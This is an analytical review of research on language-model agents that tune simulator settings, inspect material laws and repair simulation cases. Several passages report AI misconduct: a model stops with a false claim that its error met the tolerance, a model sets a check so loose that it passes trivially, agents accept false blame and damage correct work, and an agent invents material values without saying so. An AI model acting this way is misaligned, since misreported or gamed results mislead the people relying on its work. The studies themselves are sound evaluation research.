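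Examples of earlier runs improved the first guess much more. On a subset of five simulators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 46.7% of tasks with one guess and 64.1% with up to ten trials. When its prompt included earlier runs at various accuracy levels, with their settings, outcomes and compute use, it solved 75.4% with one guess. An engineer with a log of old runs might get more from a single informed guess than from ten uninformed trials. But with the same examples, the model's success rate with up to ten trials fell to 46.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest that the examples kept the model close to the values it had seen, which helps a first guess but limits exploration afterwards.

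### Two ways of counting cost

In multi-round mode, the models used on average 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as the scan on the tasks they solved (1.5 to 2.5 times in the conference version). This average leaves out failed tasks, regardless of how much solver time they used. A model that solved half its tasks with little computing would therefore look efficient even if it used all ten trials on each of the others and failed.

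Cao and colleagues therefore also report the cost of all runs, including failures. The last column below divides that figure by the model's success rate to estimate the cost per solved task. All costs are relative to the scan, which solves every task at a cost of 1.

| Model | Successes only | All runs | Estimated cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
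| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7 | 2.08 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.3 | 2.89 | 4.1 |

With failures included, three of the five models cost more than the scan. Per solved task, all five do.

Cao and colleagues attribute the high all-runs costs to failed tasks that kept adding runs until they reached the cap of ten trials. This doesn't fully explain the figures, because including failures raises relative cost only for Llama, when it should do so for every model. Different averaging methods may explain part of the discrepancy. The successes-only figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values, but the paper doesn't specify how it averages the all-runs figures.

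Some failed runs also use less computation than the scan. In one published log, a model had to choose the grid spacing for simulating heat flow in a square plate with an error of at most 0.0003. It tried spacings of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.025, and the last gave an error of 0.000307. The model then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248 before stopping with the false claim that 0.000307 met the tolerance. These last four trials used 74% of the run's 57 million operations. The trials at 0.0245 and 0.0248 added almost no information, because the solver had evidently rounded both spacings to the same grid as 0.025.

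The scan's answer was a spacing of 0.01. In the log's checking runs, a single run at 0.0125 costs 130 million, so the scan must have cost more than twice as much as the model's eight trials. Including a failure like this one in the average lowers the model's relative cost. The model could have used the errors to choose a better spacing. Each halving of the spacing had cut the error roughly fourfold, which suggests that 0.02 would have passed at a cost of about 22 million.

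Other models stopped too early or too late. In another heat-flow task, a model set such a loose stopping threshold that the solver stopped after one iteration. The checking run, with a threshold ten times tighter, also stopped after one, so the two results matched exactly and the model accepted the answer. This took only 10,201 operations. In a simulation of flow around obstacles, a model had a converged result on its first trial but refined the grid five more times. The total computation rose about 15,000-fold (the paper's text gives 1,500), and the last run failed.

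In single-round mode, counting failed guesses makes a model appear to use even less computing. Successful guesses use on average 2.3 to 5 times as much computing as the least demanding adequate setting found by the scan. With failures included, the range falls to between 0.49 and 1.17 times, because many failed guesses were coarse settings that ran quickly. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest figure, but more than half of its guesses failed. Someone still has to solve the failed tasks, and many of them require high accuracy, which takes the most computing.

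### When to use a plain search

Cao and colleagues recommend using a model's first guess only for a quick preview, when accuracy and the amount of computation matter little. For accurate work, they advise letting the model start a program that scans through values instead of choosing each value itself. The models in the benchmark could not do this, but a coding agent with a command line could write a short script that doubles the grid until the answer settles. This would also take fewer model calls than a loop with one call per trial.

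A scan works well when one setting is in doubt and finer values reliably improve the answer. Other simple methods do about as well then. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, used 1.08 times as much computation as the scan.

Cao and colleagues combined the two by letting the model choose where the scan starts. Success rose by 8.6 percentage points over the model's own trial and error, but the method used nearly twice as much computation as a plain scan. The models tended to start with settings that were too fine, and the scan could only make them finer. In one shock-tube task, the model set the parameter that controls the time step to 0.1 when 0.5 would have been enough, which took 13.8 times as much computation. The smaller step accounts for a factor of about five, and most of the rest probably comes from a checking run with a step half as long. Cao and colleagues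 recommend steering the model toward intermediate values, but starting the scan with coarse settings avoids the problem.

The scan does not outperform the models on every simulator. On EPOCH, GPT-OSS-120B solved 95.1% of tasks with less than a third of the scan's computation, while GPT-5 solved 77.7% with about five times the scan's computation. EPOCH is the only simulator in the benchmark that physicists use for production work, so averages from the other 11 may not predict how a given model will do on a production simulator.

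A scan also becomes impractical when several settings interact. Trying 20 values of each takes 20 runs for one setting but 8,000 for three. A common alternative is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the earlier results and uses it to choose the next trial. Cao and colleagues report that it solved 63% of their single-setting tasks at high accuracy, compared with an average of 73% for the language models. At low accuracy, they found the language models about twice as efficient as Bayesian optimization (2.13 against 1.05, where 1 matches the scan). Most of that lead comes from one heat-flow simulator, on which the language models averaged 16.81. Without it, the language models average 0.66 and Bayesian optimization 0.55, so both are less efficient than the scan.

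Another way to save solver runs is to test settings first on a substitute that needs less computation. *CAED-Agent*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, trains a small neural network to predict the error and computation for each setting. The language model tests settings on this network and sends only the most promising ones to the solver. With OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated trials, this raised a combined score for success and computational efficiency from 1.14 to 1.73 on gas-flow tasks like the shock tube. The score leaves out the computation for training, which used about 4,000 sampled settings for each simulator. The test had only around 75 tasks per simulator, so the network would have to be reused many times to save more computation than its training required.

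Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, tested an agent on a problem with 12 parameters, far too many to scan. The agent adjusted a simulation of the universe until the simulation reproduced a target pattern of matter clustering. Over 20 experiments, the agent needed a median of 8.5 full simulations, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimization.

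The agent had a lot of information that the Bayesian method lacked. It could read the simulator's code and documentation, a guide with experts' rules of thumb, and notes from its own earlier trials. It could also run a fast approximate simulator, and the comparison did not count those runs. In most runs it changed only two to five of the 12 parameters, and the guide included advice on which to hold constant and which to adjust. Tirapongprasert and Ho have not yet tested the agent without each of these aids, so the saving could come mainly from the guide or the fast simulator rather than the model's judgment.

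## A second agent that inspects material models

In SimulCost, detecting an inaccurate result required another solver run. A language model can also look for faults by reading code, which takes no solver time. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested such a verifier on material laws.

A material law, or constitutive model, gives the stress in a material for any deformation. A structural solver needs one for every material in the simulation. Engineers fit the law to a few laboratory tests and then rely on it for untested loads. In this study, one agent, the Creator, writes the law as a small neural network in Python. A second agent, the Inspector, reads the code and checks it against nine physical requirements.

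### How a law can fit the data and break the physics

The study covers rubber, brain tissue and pig skin, and treats all three as hyperelastic, meaning that they store energy when they deform and return all of it when released. The network computes the stored energy Ψ from the deformation gradient **F**, a 3×3 matrix that describes how the material at a point stretches, shears and turns. With no deformation, **F** is the identity matrix **I**. The stress **P** follows from how quickly Ψ changes with **F**, less a pressure that keeps the volume constant. The requirements include:

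- Stress normalization, **P**(**I**) = 0. A material that nobody has deformed has no stress in it.
- Objectivity, Ψ(**QF**) = Ψ(**F**) for every rotation **Q**. Turning a stretched specimen, or walking around it, does not change the energy it stores.
- Material symmetry, Ψ(**FQ**ᵀ) = Ψ(**F**). If the material has no preferred direction, turning the specimen before stretching it makes no difference either.

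Laboratory data are a poor test of these requirements. Each rubber dataset has 15 points for each of three tests, and in all three the machine pulls along fixed axes, so only the diagonal entries of **F** differ from zero. A simple correct law for rubber is Ψ = (μ/2)(*S* − 3), where μ is a stiffness and *S* is the sum of the squares of all nine entries. Suppose an agent sums the squares of only the three diagonal entries. The faulty law matches the correct one at every data point. But if an unstretched block makes a quarter turn, two diagonal entries of **F** drop from 1 to 0, and the faulty law gives an energy of −μ instead of zero. In a simulation of a rolling tyre, this error would make the stored energy change with rotation alone.

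Zero stress at rest is harder to achieve for skin, because its fibres make it stiffer in one direction. Suppose the law contains a term *c*(*I*₄ − 1), where *I*₄ is the square of the stretch along the fibres. The term is zero at rest, but its slope is not, so the law predicts tension in relaxed skin. The pressure cannot cancel this tension because it acts equally in all directions. Squaring the bracket makes the slope zero at rest, which removes the tension.

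### Violations with and without the Inspector

A program first checks that the Creator's code runs, trains on the data, makes predictions, and can save and reload the network. The Inspector then gives a verdict on each of the nine requirements, with reasons. If it flags a violation, the Creator revises the code. After the Inspector approves a law, the Creator writes two more versions to improve the fit, and each must pass the same checks. The run returns the most accurate of the three approved laws.

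Tacke and colleagues wrote a numerical test for each requirement to find out which laws met it. The objectivity test, for example, compares Ψ before and after nine rotations at 35 or more deformations. A failure is a definite counterexample, but a pass only means that the test found none. In one variant of the experiment, the Inspector could run these tests as tools but was told to do so only when unsure.

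Each configuration ran ten times on each of four datasets and produced three laws per run, for a total of 120. The table shows the share of these laws that failed at least one numerical test.

| Model | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53% | 40% | 17% |

(The paper's abstract has lower violation rates for Opus and higher ones for Kimi, apparently from an earlier version with three datasets.)

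With the Inspector, the number of faulty laws from Opus fell from about 12 to six. That difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). The test also assumes that all 120 laws are independent, but the three from each run are not, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. By the same test, Kimi's improvement is borderline without tools and far too large to be chance with them.

Tools made a bigger difference to Kimi because of how it used them. It ran either all the tests or none, so many of its verdicts repeated the numerical results. Opus usually ran one or two, and in a few cases it was wrongly confident about a requirement it had not tested.

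The Inspector did little harm to the fit, which Tacke and colleagues measure by R² (1 is perfect). On rubber, every run in every configuration scored close to 1 except one run of Opus with the Inspector, which scored 0.66. On skin, the hardest material to model, Kimi averaged 0.59 alone because some runs went badly wrong. It did better with the Inspector and better still with tools.

A law that satisfies the physics can still fit the data badly. The best brain-tissue law from ten runs of Opus with the Inspector passed all the tests, but its R² was 0.45 in tension, compared with 0.98 in shear. Tacke and colleagues required the agents to use a mathematical description of deformation that suits brain tissue poorly. The best human-designed law uses a different description and reaches an R² of 0.96 in tension.

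### What the Inspector cost

The costs below are additions to a run of the Creator alone, which used roughly 40,000 tokens with Opus and 32,000 with Kimi.

| Configuration | Extra tokens | Extra cost per run | Extra trainings per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, no tools | +58% | $0.25 | about 1 |
| Opus, tools | +79% | $0.24 | 0.08 |
| Kimi, no tools | +52% | $0.01 | 0.2 |
| Kimi, tools | +229% | $0.05 | 1.6 |

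With tools, Opus used more tokens but did not cost more. The Inspector read more text, but the Creator had fewer laws to rewrite and so produced less output. Judging by the figures, an output token costs about five times as much as an input token.

Whenever the Inspector flags a law, the Creator has to revise it, which requires an extra training run. With Opus and no tools, nearly all of these runs followed false alarms. Tacke and colleagues ran the numerical tests on a random sample of the flagged laws, and 97% met every requirement. Kimi's flags were mostly right, as 63% of the laws it flagged without tools and 80% of those it flagged with tools had a real violation.

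These figures allow a rough count for all 40 runs of each configuration, assuming that every flag led to one extra training and that the samples were representative.

| Configuration | Flags | Flags on faulty laws | Faulty laws approved | Share of faulty laws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, no tools | 40 | 1 | 6 | 1 in 7 |
| Opus, tools | 3 | 1–3 | 8 | 11–27% |
| Kimi, no tools | 8 | 5 | 48 | 9% |
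| Kimi, tools | 64 | 51 | 20 | 72% |

Without tools, then, both Inspectors missed most of the violations. Opus flagged many laws but mostly the wrong ones, and Kimi flagged very few.

The few catches do not fully explain the improvement. A repair in the first round can carry over to both later versions, so Kimi's five catches could account for up to 15 of the 16 faulty laws that the Inspector removed. For Opus, one catch could account for three of the six. The rest of the improvement may be chance, but some unnecessary revisions may also have helped, because the Inspector's prompt contains hints on how to build each requirement into a network and the Creator's prompt does not.

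The extra cost per faulty law avoided was about $1.70 with Opus and no tools, and between two and five cents with Kimi. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of an engineer's time. Each extra training took a few minutes or less on an ordinary computer. If each revision instead needed one of the long solver runs that SimulCost stands in for, 39 false alarms in 40 runs would be expensive.

Tacke and colleagues restricted the tools because they wanted to measure what the language models understood, but a user doesn't have that reason to restrict them. The numerical tests use no tokens, and a program could run them on every law and send any failure back to the Creator. No law that the study defines as faulty would then get through. An Inspector would still be useful for requirements that nobody has turned into a test.

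### Catch rate, fix rate and damage

A loop can repair a failure only if the verifier catches it and the correction then works. The share of failures repaired is therefore the catch rate times the fix rate. Corrections that follow false alarms can also break work that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, combines these effects in one formula:

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)\,cr$$

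Here *p* is the share of work that is correct before checking and *p*′ the share afterwards. The verifier catches a share *c* of the errors, and the agent fixes a share *r* of those. The verifier also wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct work, and the agent damages a share *b* of that flagged work.

Dastidar measured these rates on office work, not simulation, using a business agent called Leni. In the clearest test, Claude Opus 4.6 edited spreadsheets, a separate program recalculated them, and a small trained model compared the new values with the request. Of the 397 tasks that went through this check, 40 had errors. The check caught eight of these (*c* = 0.20) and raised no false alarms. The agent repaired six of the eight (*r* = 0.75), so the loop repaired 15% of the failures.

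Verification led to six repairs in 400 tasks, which raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. That is about a seventh of the whole system's 11-point gain over the bare model. Dastidar attributes the other 9.5 points to better prompts and software around the model.

Improving the verifier would help more than improving the repairs. Fixing all eight errors it caught would repair two more tasks, while catching all 40 errors and fixing them at the same rate would repair 24 more. The choice of verifier also seemed to matter. Repairs fell from six to two in a single run where Opus 4.6 checked its own spreadsheets. Dastidar heads the company that sells Leni, and nobody outside it has repeated the tests.

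Tacke and colleagues report that the Creator resolved 90% of the violations flagged by Opus at the next attempt, and 72% of those flagged by Kimi. The Inspector decided what counted as resolved, so these are not necessarily the rates at which real errors were fixed. Almost all of Opus's flags were false alarms, so the 90% mostly reflects the Inspector no longer flagging laws that had been correct from the start.

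Only about three of every 100 laws the Opus Inspector flagged were faulty, so even if the Creator fixed all three, breaking more than three of the other 97 would leave the user worse off. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule for language-model agents. Another repair is worthwhile only if the chance that the current work is correct is below *r*/(*r* + *b*), where *r* is the chance that a repair fixes faulty work and *b* is the chance that it breaks correct work. In a deliberately difficult setting with school mathematics problems, stopping by a rule of this kind raised the share of correct answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always making five repairs, and it needed 0.72 repairs on average.

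Adding an Inspector can make the results much worse. Tacke and colleagues repeated the synthetic-rubber experiment with prompts that named the nine requirements without explaining them. When the Opus Creator worked alone, 83% of its laws met all nine, but with the Inspector, none of the 30 approved laws did.

Without tools, the Inspector wrongly flagged violations of several requirements. One of these concerns extreme changes in volume, so a material with constant volume cannot violate it. In nearly every round, the Creator responded by adding a term that depends on the determinant of **F**, the ratio of the new volume to the old. All 30 laws then failed the test of material symmetry. With tools, the Inspector could check its objections by calculation, and 90% of the laws passed.

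The drop to zero probably overstates the physical harm. Rotating a specimen leaves the determinant at 1, so a term that depends only on the determinant passes the rotation part of the test. But the test also includes mirror images, which change the determinant to −1, and no real deformation does that. At constant volume, such a term adds only a uniform pressure, which the pressure in the stress formula cancels. The laws might therefore have worked in a simulation, although Tacke and colleagues also found that the laws' accuracy became more erratic.

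How often a false alarm leads to damage depends heavily on the model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested general agents by falsely accusing them of mistakes, for example through misleading notes in a project's files. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the blame and damaged correct work in 35% of its runs, Grok-4.5 in 21% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2%. The harm from an inspector that raises many false alarms could therefore vary widely depending on which model the Creator uses.

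False alarms are much rarer when an agent can test its work by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that carry out computing tasks from a command line. When their own checks reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first candidate and the final answer, even though the checks missed many errors and many others remained after the agents found them.

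### A verifier that becomes more lenient

A strict verifier that often raises false alarms can keep a correction loop running until the loop reaches its cap. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by lowering the verifier's standard. The system turns an engineering problem, such as scheduling power stations and a battery, into an optimization program, and a Verifier compares the program with the original problem before the solver starts.

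Zhou and colleagues describe the Verifier as strict and say it does not allow arbitrary deletion of hard constraints, but their published prompt is much more permissive. It tells the model to pass a program by default and to reject it only for a catastrophic error, such as maximizing a cost that should be minimized or leaving out the balance of supply and demand. It also describes removing constraints as a compromise to encourage when this makes an unsolvable problem solvable. After more than five consecutive failures, the prompt adds an instruction to relax the standard, and after more than eight, an instruction to relax it further and reject only "fundamental errors".

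In one of the example problems, a power station can raise its output by at most 200 MW per hour and lower it by at most 180 MW per hour. Human experts listed these limits among the conditions any workable schedule must meet. A program that omits them still balances supply and demand, so the Verifier could pass it, and the solver might then produce a schedule that the station cannot follow.

A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Suppose that half of the programs are sound and that the Verifier at first passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. Half of all programs pass, and 90% of those are sound. If leniency raises the two rates to 98% and 60%, then 79% pass, but only 62% of those are sound. The pass rate has risen by 29 points without any improvement in the programs. (These rates are for illustration.)

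Human experts confirmed whether each solution was workable, so the published results do not depend on the Verifier's verdicts. EngiAgent found workable solutions to 34 of 53 problems with GPT-4o, 27 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 with DeepSeek-V3. Only one or two solutions per model had numerical results but broke a constraint, so the lenient Verifier seems to have accepted few bad answers. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often a problem reached the relaxed standard, which may have been rare. Removing the Verifier greatly reduced the share of workable solutions with GPT-4o, so even a permissive check was useful.

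With GPT-4o, the system cost $0.51 per problem, or about $0.80 per workable solution. An engineer who counted every program the Verifier passed as workable could get a lower figure just because the standard had dropped. Recording which standard each program passed would prevent this. A program that passed only the most lenient standard could go to a person for review, as in the last step of CAX-Agent's design.

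## Faults that the feedback does not locate

A verifier can correctly report that a case is faulty without showing where the fault is. Suppose a case has eight files and one of them contains an error. If the error message names the file, the agent rewrites that file and the case runs. If the message is only "failed", the agent has to guess. If it never tries the same file twice, it needs 4.5 rewrites on average, and with a cap of three rewrites it succeeds three times in eight.

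These figures assume that exactly one file is wrong, that all eight are equally suspect, that rewriting the faulty file always fixes it, and that rewriting a sound file does no harm. The third assumption matters a great deal. If rewriting the faulty file works only half the time, an agent that doesn't know where the fault is can't tell whether it chose the wrong file or rewrote the right one badly. After eight failures, it has to go through all the files again.

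| | Message includes the file's name | Message is only "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Every fix works: average rewrites | 1 | 4.5 |
| Every fix works: success within three | 100% | 37.5% |
| Half of fixes work: average rewrites | 2 | 12.5 |
| Half of fixes work: success within three | 87.5% | 19% |

The agent also needs a record of which files it has already tried. If it picked a file at random each time, it would need eight rewrites on average instead of 4.5, even if every fix worked. Rewriting all eight files at once would take only one solver run, but it would use eight times as much output as rewriting one file and could introduce errors into any of the seven correct files.

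### Two planted faults in OpenFOAM

Kumar (2026), in *IteraSim RAG*, tested how an agent finds real faults of this kind. IteraSim has an Architect, an InputWriter and a Reviewer, much like MetaOpenFOAM. It searches a library of OpenFOAM documents and tutorials, and is limited to ten correction rounds. Kumar broke the lid-driven cavity case in two ways and told the agent only that the solver had stopped with a fatal error.

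In the first test, Kumar deleted the viscosity, `nu`, from the file `transportProperties`. The agent found no log, looked through the case files, and tried the `Allrun` script, which failed for an unrelated reason. It then ran the solver directly and got a message that `nu` was missing from `transportProperties`. The InputWriter restored the entry, and the next run reached the end time.

The message gave the exact location of the fault but not the missing value. According to Kumar, the agent wrote 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, which is roughly the viscosity of air. The standard cavity case uses 0.01, almost 700 times higher. Kumar reports that the run recovered the standard solution, but a viscosity that low would produce a quite different flow, so either the published value is a misprint or the repair was wrong.

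In the second test, Kumar cut the list of corner points in `blockMeshDict` from eight to six. The meshing program stopped with the message "Point label (6) out of range 0..5 in block". This could mean that the list was too short or that the block referred to the wrong point, so the agent had to open the file to find out. It added the two missing corners, rebuilt the mesh, checked it and ran the solver. The resulting pressure matched the reference almost exactly. The agent could work out the missing corners from the file because six corners of a box determine the other two, whereas nothing in the damaged `transportProperties` file determined the viscosity.

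The agent made both repairs within the ten rounds. Kumar also built two harder faults but has not yet published tests of them. One is a mismatch between a turbulence model and its wall condition, which produces warnings but no fatal error. In the other, Kumar set the limits for mesh quality so strictly that a usable mesh fails them. The meshing program finishes with about 66,000 faces that break the limits. An agent that trusted this result would try to improve the mesh, but the fault is in the file that sets the limits.

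From internal runs of the full system, Kumar describes four classes of failure:

1. Incompatible boundary conditions take two or three rounds to correct, because IteraSim's reference notes specify which condition to use.
2. Mismatched turbulence settings take three or four rounds, also with the help of the notes.
3. Poor meshes use up much more of the ten-round budget.
4. Requests for unusual solvers run to the limit, because neither the log nor the library contains the knowledge that the agent needs.

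In the fourth class, the InputWriter produces a plausible file with incorrect syntax. The Reviewer asks for a correction, but a new search of the library returns much the same passages. In a separate test of the search, a request to simulate particles in a column of air retrieved only three of the nine terms that Kumar expected. SwarmFoam has a similar problem with "unknown type" errors, which its Reviewer cannot connect to a particular file.

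The evidence for these classes is limited. Kumar gives no counts for them and tested only two planted faults, both in one of OpenFOAM's simplest cases. Kumar has not yet run the full agent on the paper's 28-case benchmark. Kumar is also the sole author and has a financial interest in IteraSim.

### A location is often not enough

The missing viscosity suggests that an agent may be unable to fix a fault even when its location is known. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this with 50 small text games. A model had to plan up to four commands that would win the game, such as "go east" and "take spork". If a command was impossible, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four calls in total.

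| Feedback | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 28% | 16% |
| Location and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives | 72% | 58% |

The basic error message already included the number of the failed command, so the second version added little. The large gain came from the list of valid commands. OpenFOAM sometimes provides such a list, as when it rejected `perfectGas` and offered `pureMixture`. It can do this for keywords, but no solver can supply the viscosity the user intended.

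Extra calls did not make up for poor feedback. On 15 of the games, with only the error message as feedback, Qwen solved four and Llama two, whether they had four calls or eight. When the feedback included the valid alternatives, Llama solved nine games with four calls and 11 with eight. The sample is small, and both models are weak by current standards.

Current models have the same difficulty when the cause of a failure is hard to see. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of a simulated robot arm in tasks with hidden obstacles, such as a transparent lid on a box, and then had fresh agents continue from failed attempts. When told only that the earlier attempt had failed, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 43% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29%. When told the hidden cause, they succeeded 93% and 71% of the time.

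In about half of the attempts where these two models missed the cause, they attributed the failure to an error in the movement and adjusted the speed, force or distance. A simulation agent would make a similar mistake if it kept reducing the time step when the fault was in a boundary condition. Revealing the cause helped less when the model was poor at carrying out the repair. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which often failed to grasp objects, reached only 61% with the cause revealed.

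Xie and colleagues also found that, with up to three attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 62% of the robot tasks when a fresh agent made each retry, and 86% when the same agent continued with its full history. This fits the eight-file example, where an agent without a record of its guesses repeats them. It also supports keeping a history of corrections, as Foam-Agent does, although the history may help more or less in simulation than in robot tasks.

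### An inspector that reads waveforms

In chip design, the first visible error can appear long after the fault that caused it. Designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a simulator compares the outputs with the expected values on each tick of a clock. If a counter goes wrong on tick 10, the output may not be wrong until tick 50. The comparison then shows when the error appeared but not when or where the fault occurred.

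Engineers trace such faults with waveforms, which are records of how each signal changes over time. In *VeriTrace*, Liu and Yu (2026) built an agent, the Inspector, that does the same. It receives the specification, the circuit code and the time of the first mismatch. It then chooses signals and a time window, reads the values, and decides whether to look elsewhere. After at most five rounds, it reports the likely cause and suggests fixes.

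A second agent, the Debugger, then edits the code, and the simulator runs again. If the number of mismatches falls, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version. This cycle can repeat up to ten times.

Liu and Yu tested the system with and without the Inspector on 156 circuit problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and running each problem three times. The Inspector raised the pass rate from 98.3% to 100%. Average token use per problem fell by about 18%, from 26,700 to 21,900, while model calls rose from 6.4 to 6.7.

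Only seven problems consistently needed debugging with both versions. The three hardest were state machines, which are circuits whose next step depends on their current state. An early mistake in such a circuit therefore affects everything that follows.

| Problem | Passes without Inspector | Tokens per run | Passes with Inspector | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0 of 3 | 348,200 | 3 of 3 | 383,600 |
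| 149 | 1 of 3 | 345,900 | 3 of 3 | 317,400 |
| 155 | 1 of 3 | 619,500 | 3 of 3 | 110,300 |

On problem 155, the Debugger without the Inspector made several failed corrections and eventually edited the whole circuit. With the Inspector, the average number of debugging calls fell from 27 to 9.

The 18% saving might be much larger, or disappear, on a different set of circuits. About 40% of it came from agents that do most of their work before the Inspector starts, so that part may be chance. All of the rest came from Problem 155. On the other six problems that needed debugging, the two versions used almost the same number of debugging tokens in total.

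The gain in solved problems is more convincing. Across the three state machines, the system used about 2 million tokens per passing run without the Inspector and 270,000 with it. Problem 137 took 10% more tokens with the Inspector, but the system produced no working circuit without it.

Liu and Yu's method depends on a test that already contains the correct outputs, which an engineer with a new simulation usually lacks. Their circuits were also small enough to record every signal, but an industrial chip may have thousands of signals. An equivalent tool for OpenFOAM could let an agent read the pressure or velocity at chosen points and times, which would help it trace an unstable solution back to the boundary where the instability began. If the first run had saved enough data, the agent would not need to run the solver again.

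### When diagnosis pays for itself

The eight-file example shows how much an agent can afford to spend on diagnosis. Suppose a diagnosis identifies the right file with probability *a*. If it is wrong, the agent guesses among the other seven files, which takes another four rewrites on average. The expected number of rewrites is then 1 + 4(1 − *a*), compared with 4.5 for guessing from the start, so the diagnosis saves

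$$4.5 - \left(1 + 4(1-a)\right) = 4a - 0.5$$

A perfect diagnosis saves 3.5 rewrites, and one that is right half the time saves 1.5. The diagnosis is worthwhile if it takes less time and compute than the rewrites it saves, including the solver run after each one. For a simulation that takes hours, even a long diagnosis that uses a lot of compute could be worthwhile. A diagnosis that is right only one time in eight (*a* = 1/8) is no better than a random guess, and a less accurate one adds rewrites.

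The saving disappears if the agent would have found the fault anyway. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested six tools that try to locate a software bug before an agent repairs it. Each tool was run with three models, giving 18 combinations. The tools reduced the tokens used for repair in 16 combinations, but total token use, including the tools' own, rose in 13. The success rate fell slightly in 17, although none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

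Without any tool, the agents found a file that needed changing in 89% to 99% of the tasks. Giving one model the exact locations, which the researchers took from the known fixes, raised its success rate by only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points but reduced the tokens it used for repair by 11% to 39%.

A description of the cause usually helped more than a location. When researchers removed clues to the location from bug reports, the success rate was 68.4% with no help, 73.0% with the exact location, and 81.4% with both location and cause. But adding the cause to the location did not help on a set of larger bugs. A model that had seen the correct fix wrote the descriptions of the cause, so an agent's own diagnosis would probably be less useful.

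The tools in this study ran on every bug, even easy ones. VeriTrace's Inspector starts only after a circuit has failed its test, so the many circuits that pass early add no diagnostic overhead. Shi and colleagues suggest using such tools on demand, for example when the bug report has few clues or the agent is struggling. In an OpenFOAM loop, the agent would skip the diagnosis when the log shows a missing keyword and use it when the solution becomes unstable without an obvious cause.

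### When the reviewer is wrong

When every file a tool suggested was wrong, the agents in Shi and colleagues' study still usually started with one of them. Most later found a correct file, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found one less than half the time on Java bugs. Weaker models may therefore have more trouble abandoning wrong suggestions.

*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026) describes a case of wrong advice in structural design. Topology optimization calculates where to put material in a part, for example to make it as stiff as possible for a given weight. In the paper's system, a Coder agent writes a program to do this, and a Reviewer agent reads any error and suggests a correction.

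In one run, the program stopped because it tried to convert part of a load into an ordinary number. The Reviewer suggested another way to read the value. According to Park and Chung, this correction introduced a new error instead of solving the original problem. The next run stopped when the program tried to multiply two arrays of incompatible sizes. The Reviewer received the new error message, and the Coder eventually produced a working program.

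The published messages suggest that the second error may instead have been there from the start. It is in a later part of the program and has no obvious connection to the load, so it may have appeared only when the program ran further. The Reviewer's advice on this error also seems incomplete. It suggested swapping the rows and columns of one array, but the result would still not have fitted the other arrays in the same formula. The Coder solved the problem in a different way.

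In either case, the loop recovered because the second run produced a new and specific message. If both messages had been "failed", the agent could not have told whether its first correction was useless, harmful, or right but incomplete. Recovery also needs spare rounds. Park and Chung's system needed between two and 12 retries on their hardest problem, which involved stress in an L-shaped part. With a cap of three, one piece of bad advice would use up a third of the retries.

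Undoing failed corrections, as VeriTrace does, limits the damage from bad advice, but it works well only if the check can show partial progress. If two of the eight files are wrong and the check gives only a pass or a fail, correcting one file still produces a fail, so an agent that changes one file at a time and undoes every unsuccessful correction will never solve the case. A count of mismatches can show that the first correction helped. However, a correct edit sometimes exposes a second fault and raises the count, and VeriTrace would then discard the edit.

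### When to stop or ask a person

When the library lacks the necessary knowledge, the warning sign appears much earlier than the ten-round limit, which Kumar argues is the right place to stop. If the second search returns the same passages as the first and the error has not changed, another eight rounds are unlikely to help. Ray and Goyal's results, which stayed flat from four to eight calls, are consistent with this.

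In the simple model of a cap, where 10% of cases are unsolvable and each attempt at the rest has a 50% chance of success, a cap of ten attempts gave an average of 2.8 attempts per case. If the agent could recognize the unsolvable cases after two attempts, the average would fall by 29% to 2.0, with no loss of solved cases. They are hard to recognize because, after two attempts, 22.5% of all cases are solvable cases that have failed twice, more than double the share that are unsolvable. Two failures are therefore a poor reason to stop, though a better one if both produced the same message and no new information.

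Before stopping, the agent can try to get new information. Xie and colleagues instructed GPT-6.1-Sol to test its assumptions with small, reversible actions, recheck completed steps, and change at least one important choice on each retry. Success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and token use fell by about 30%. A simulation agent could similarly test one suspected cause at a time by running a few time steps on a coarse mesh.

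Sometimes an agent lacks a fact about the user's problem that no test can reveal. In *PDE-Agents*, Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026) asked an agent to simulate heat flow in three fictional materials. Without access to a database of the materials' properties, the agent invented values and completed all ten simulations. It set the thermal conductivity of one material as much as 2,080 times too low. Because none of the runs failed, a correction loop triggered by solver errors would not have started.

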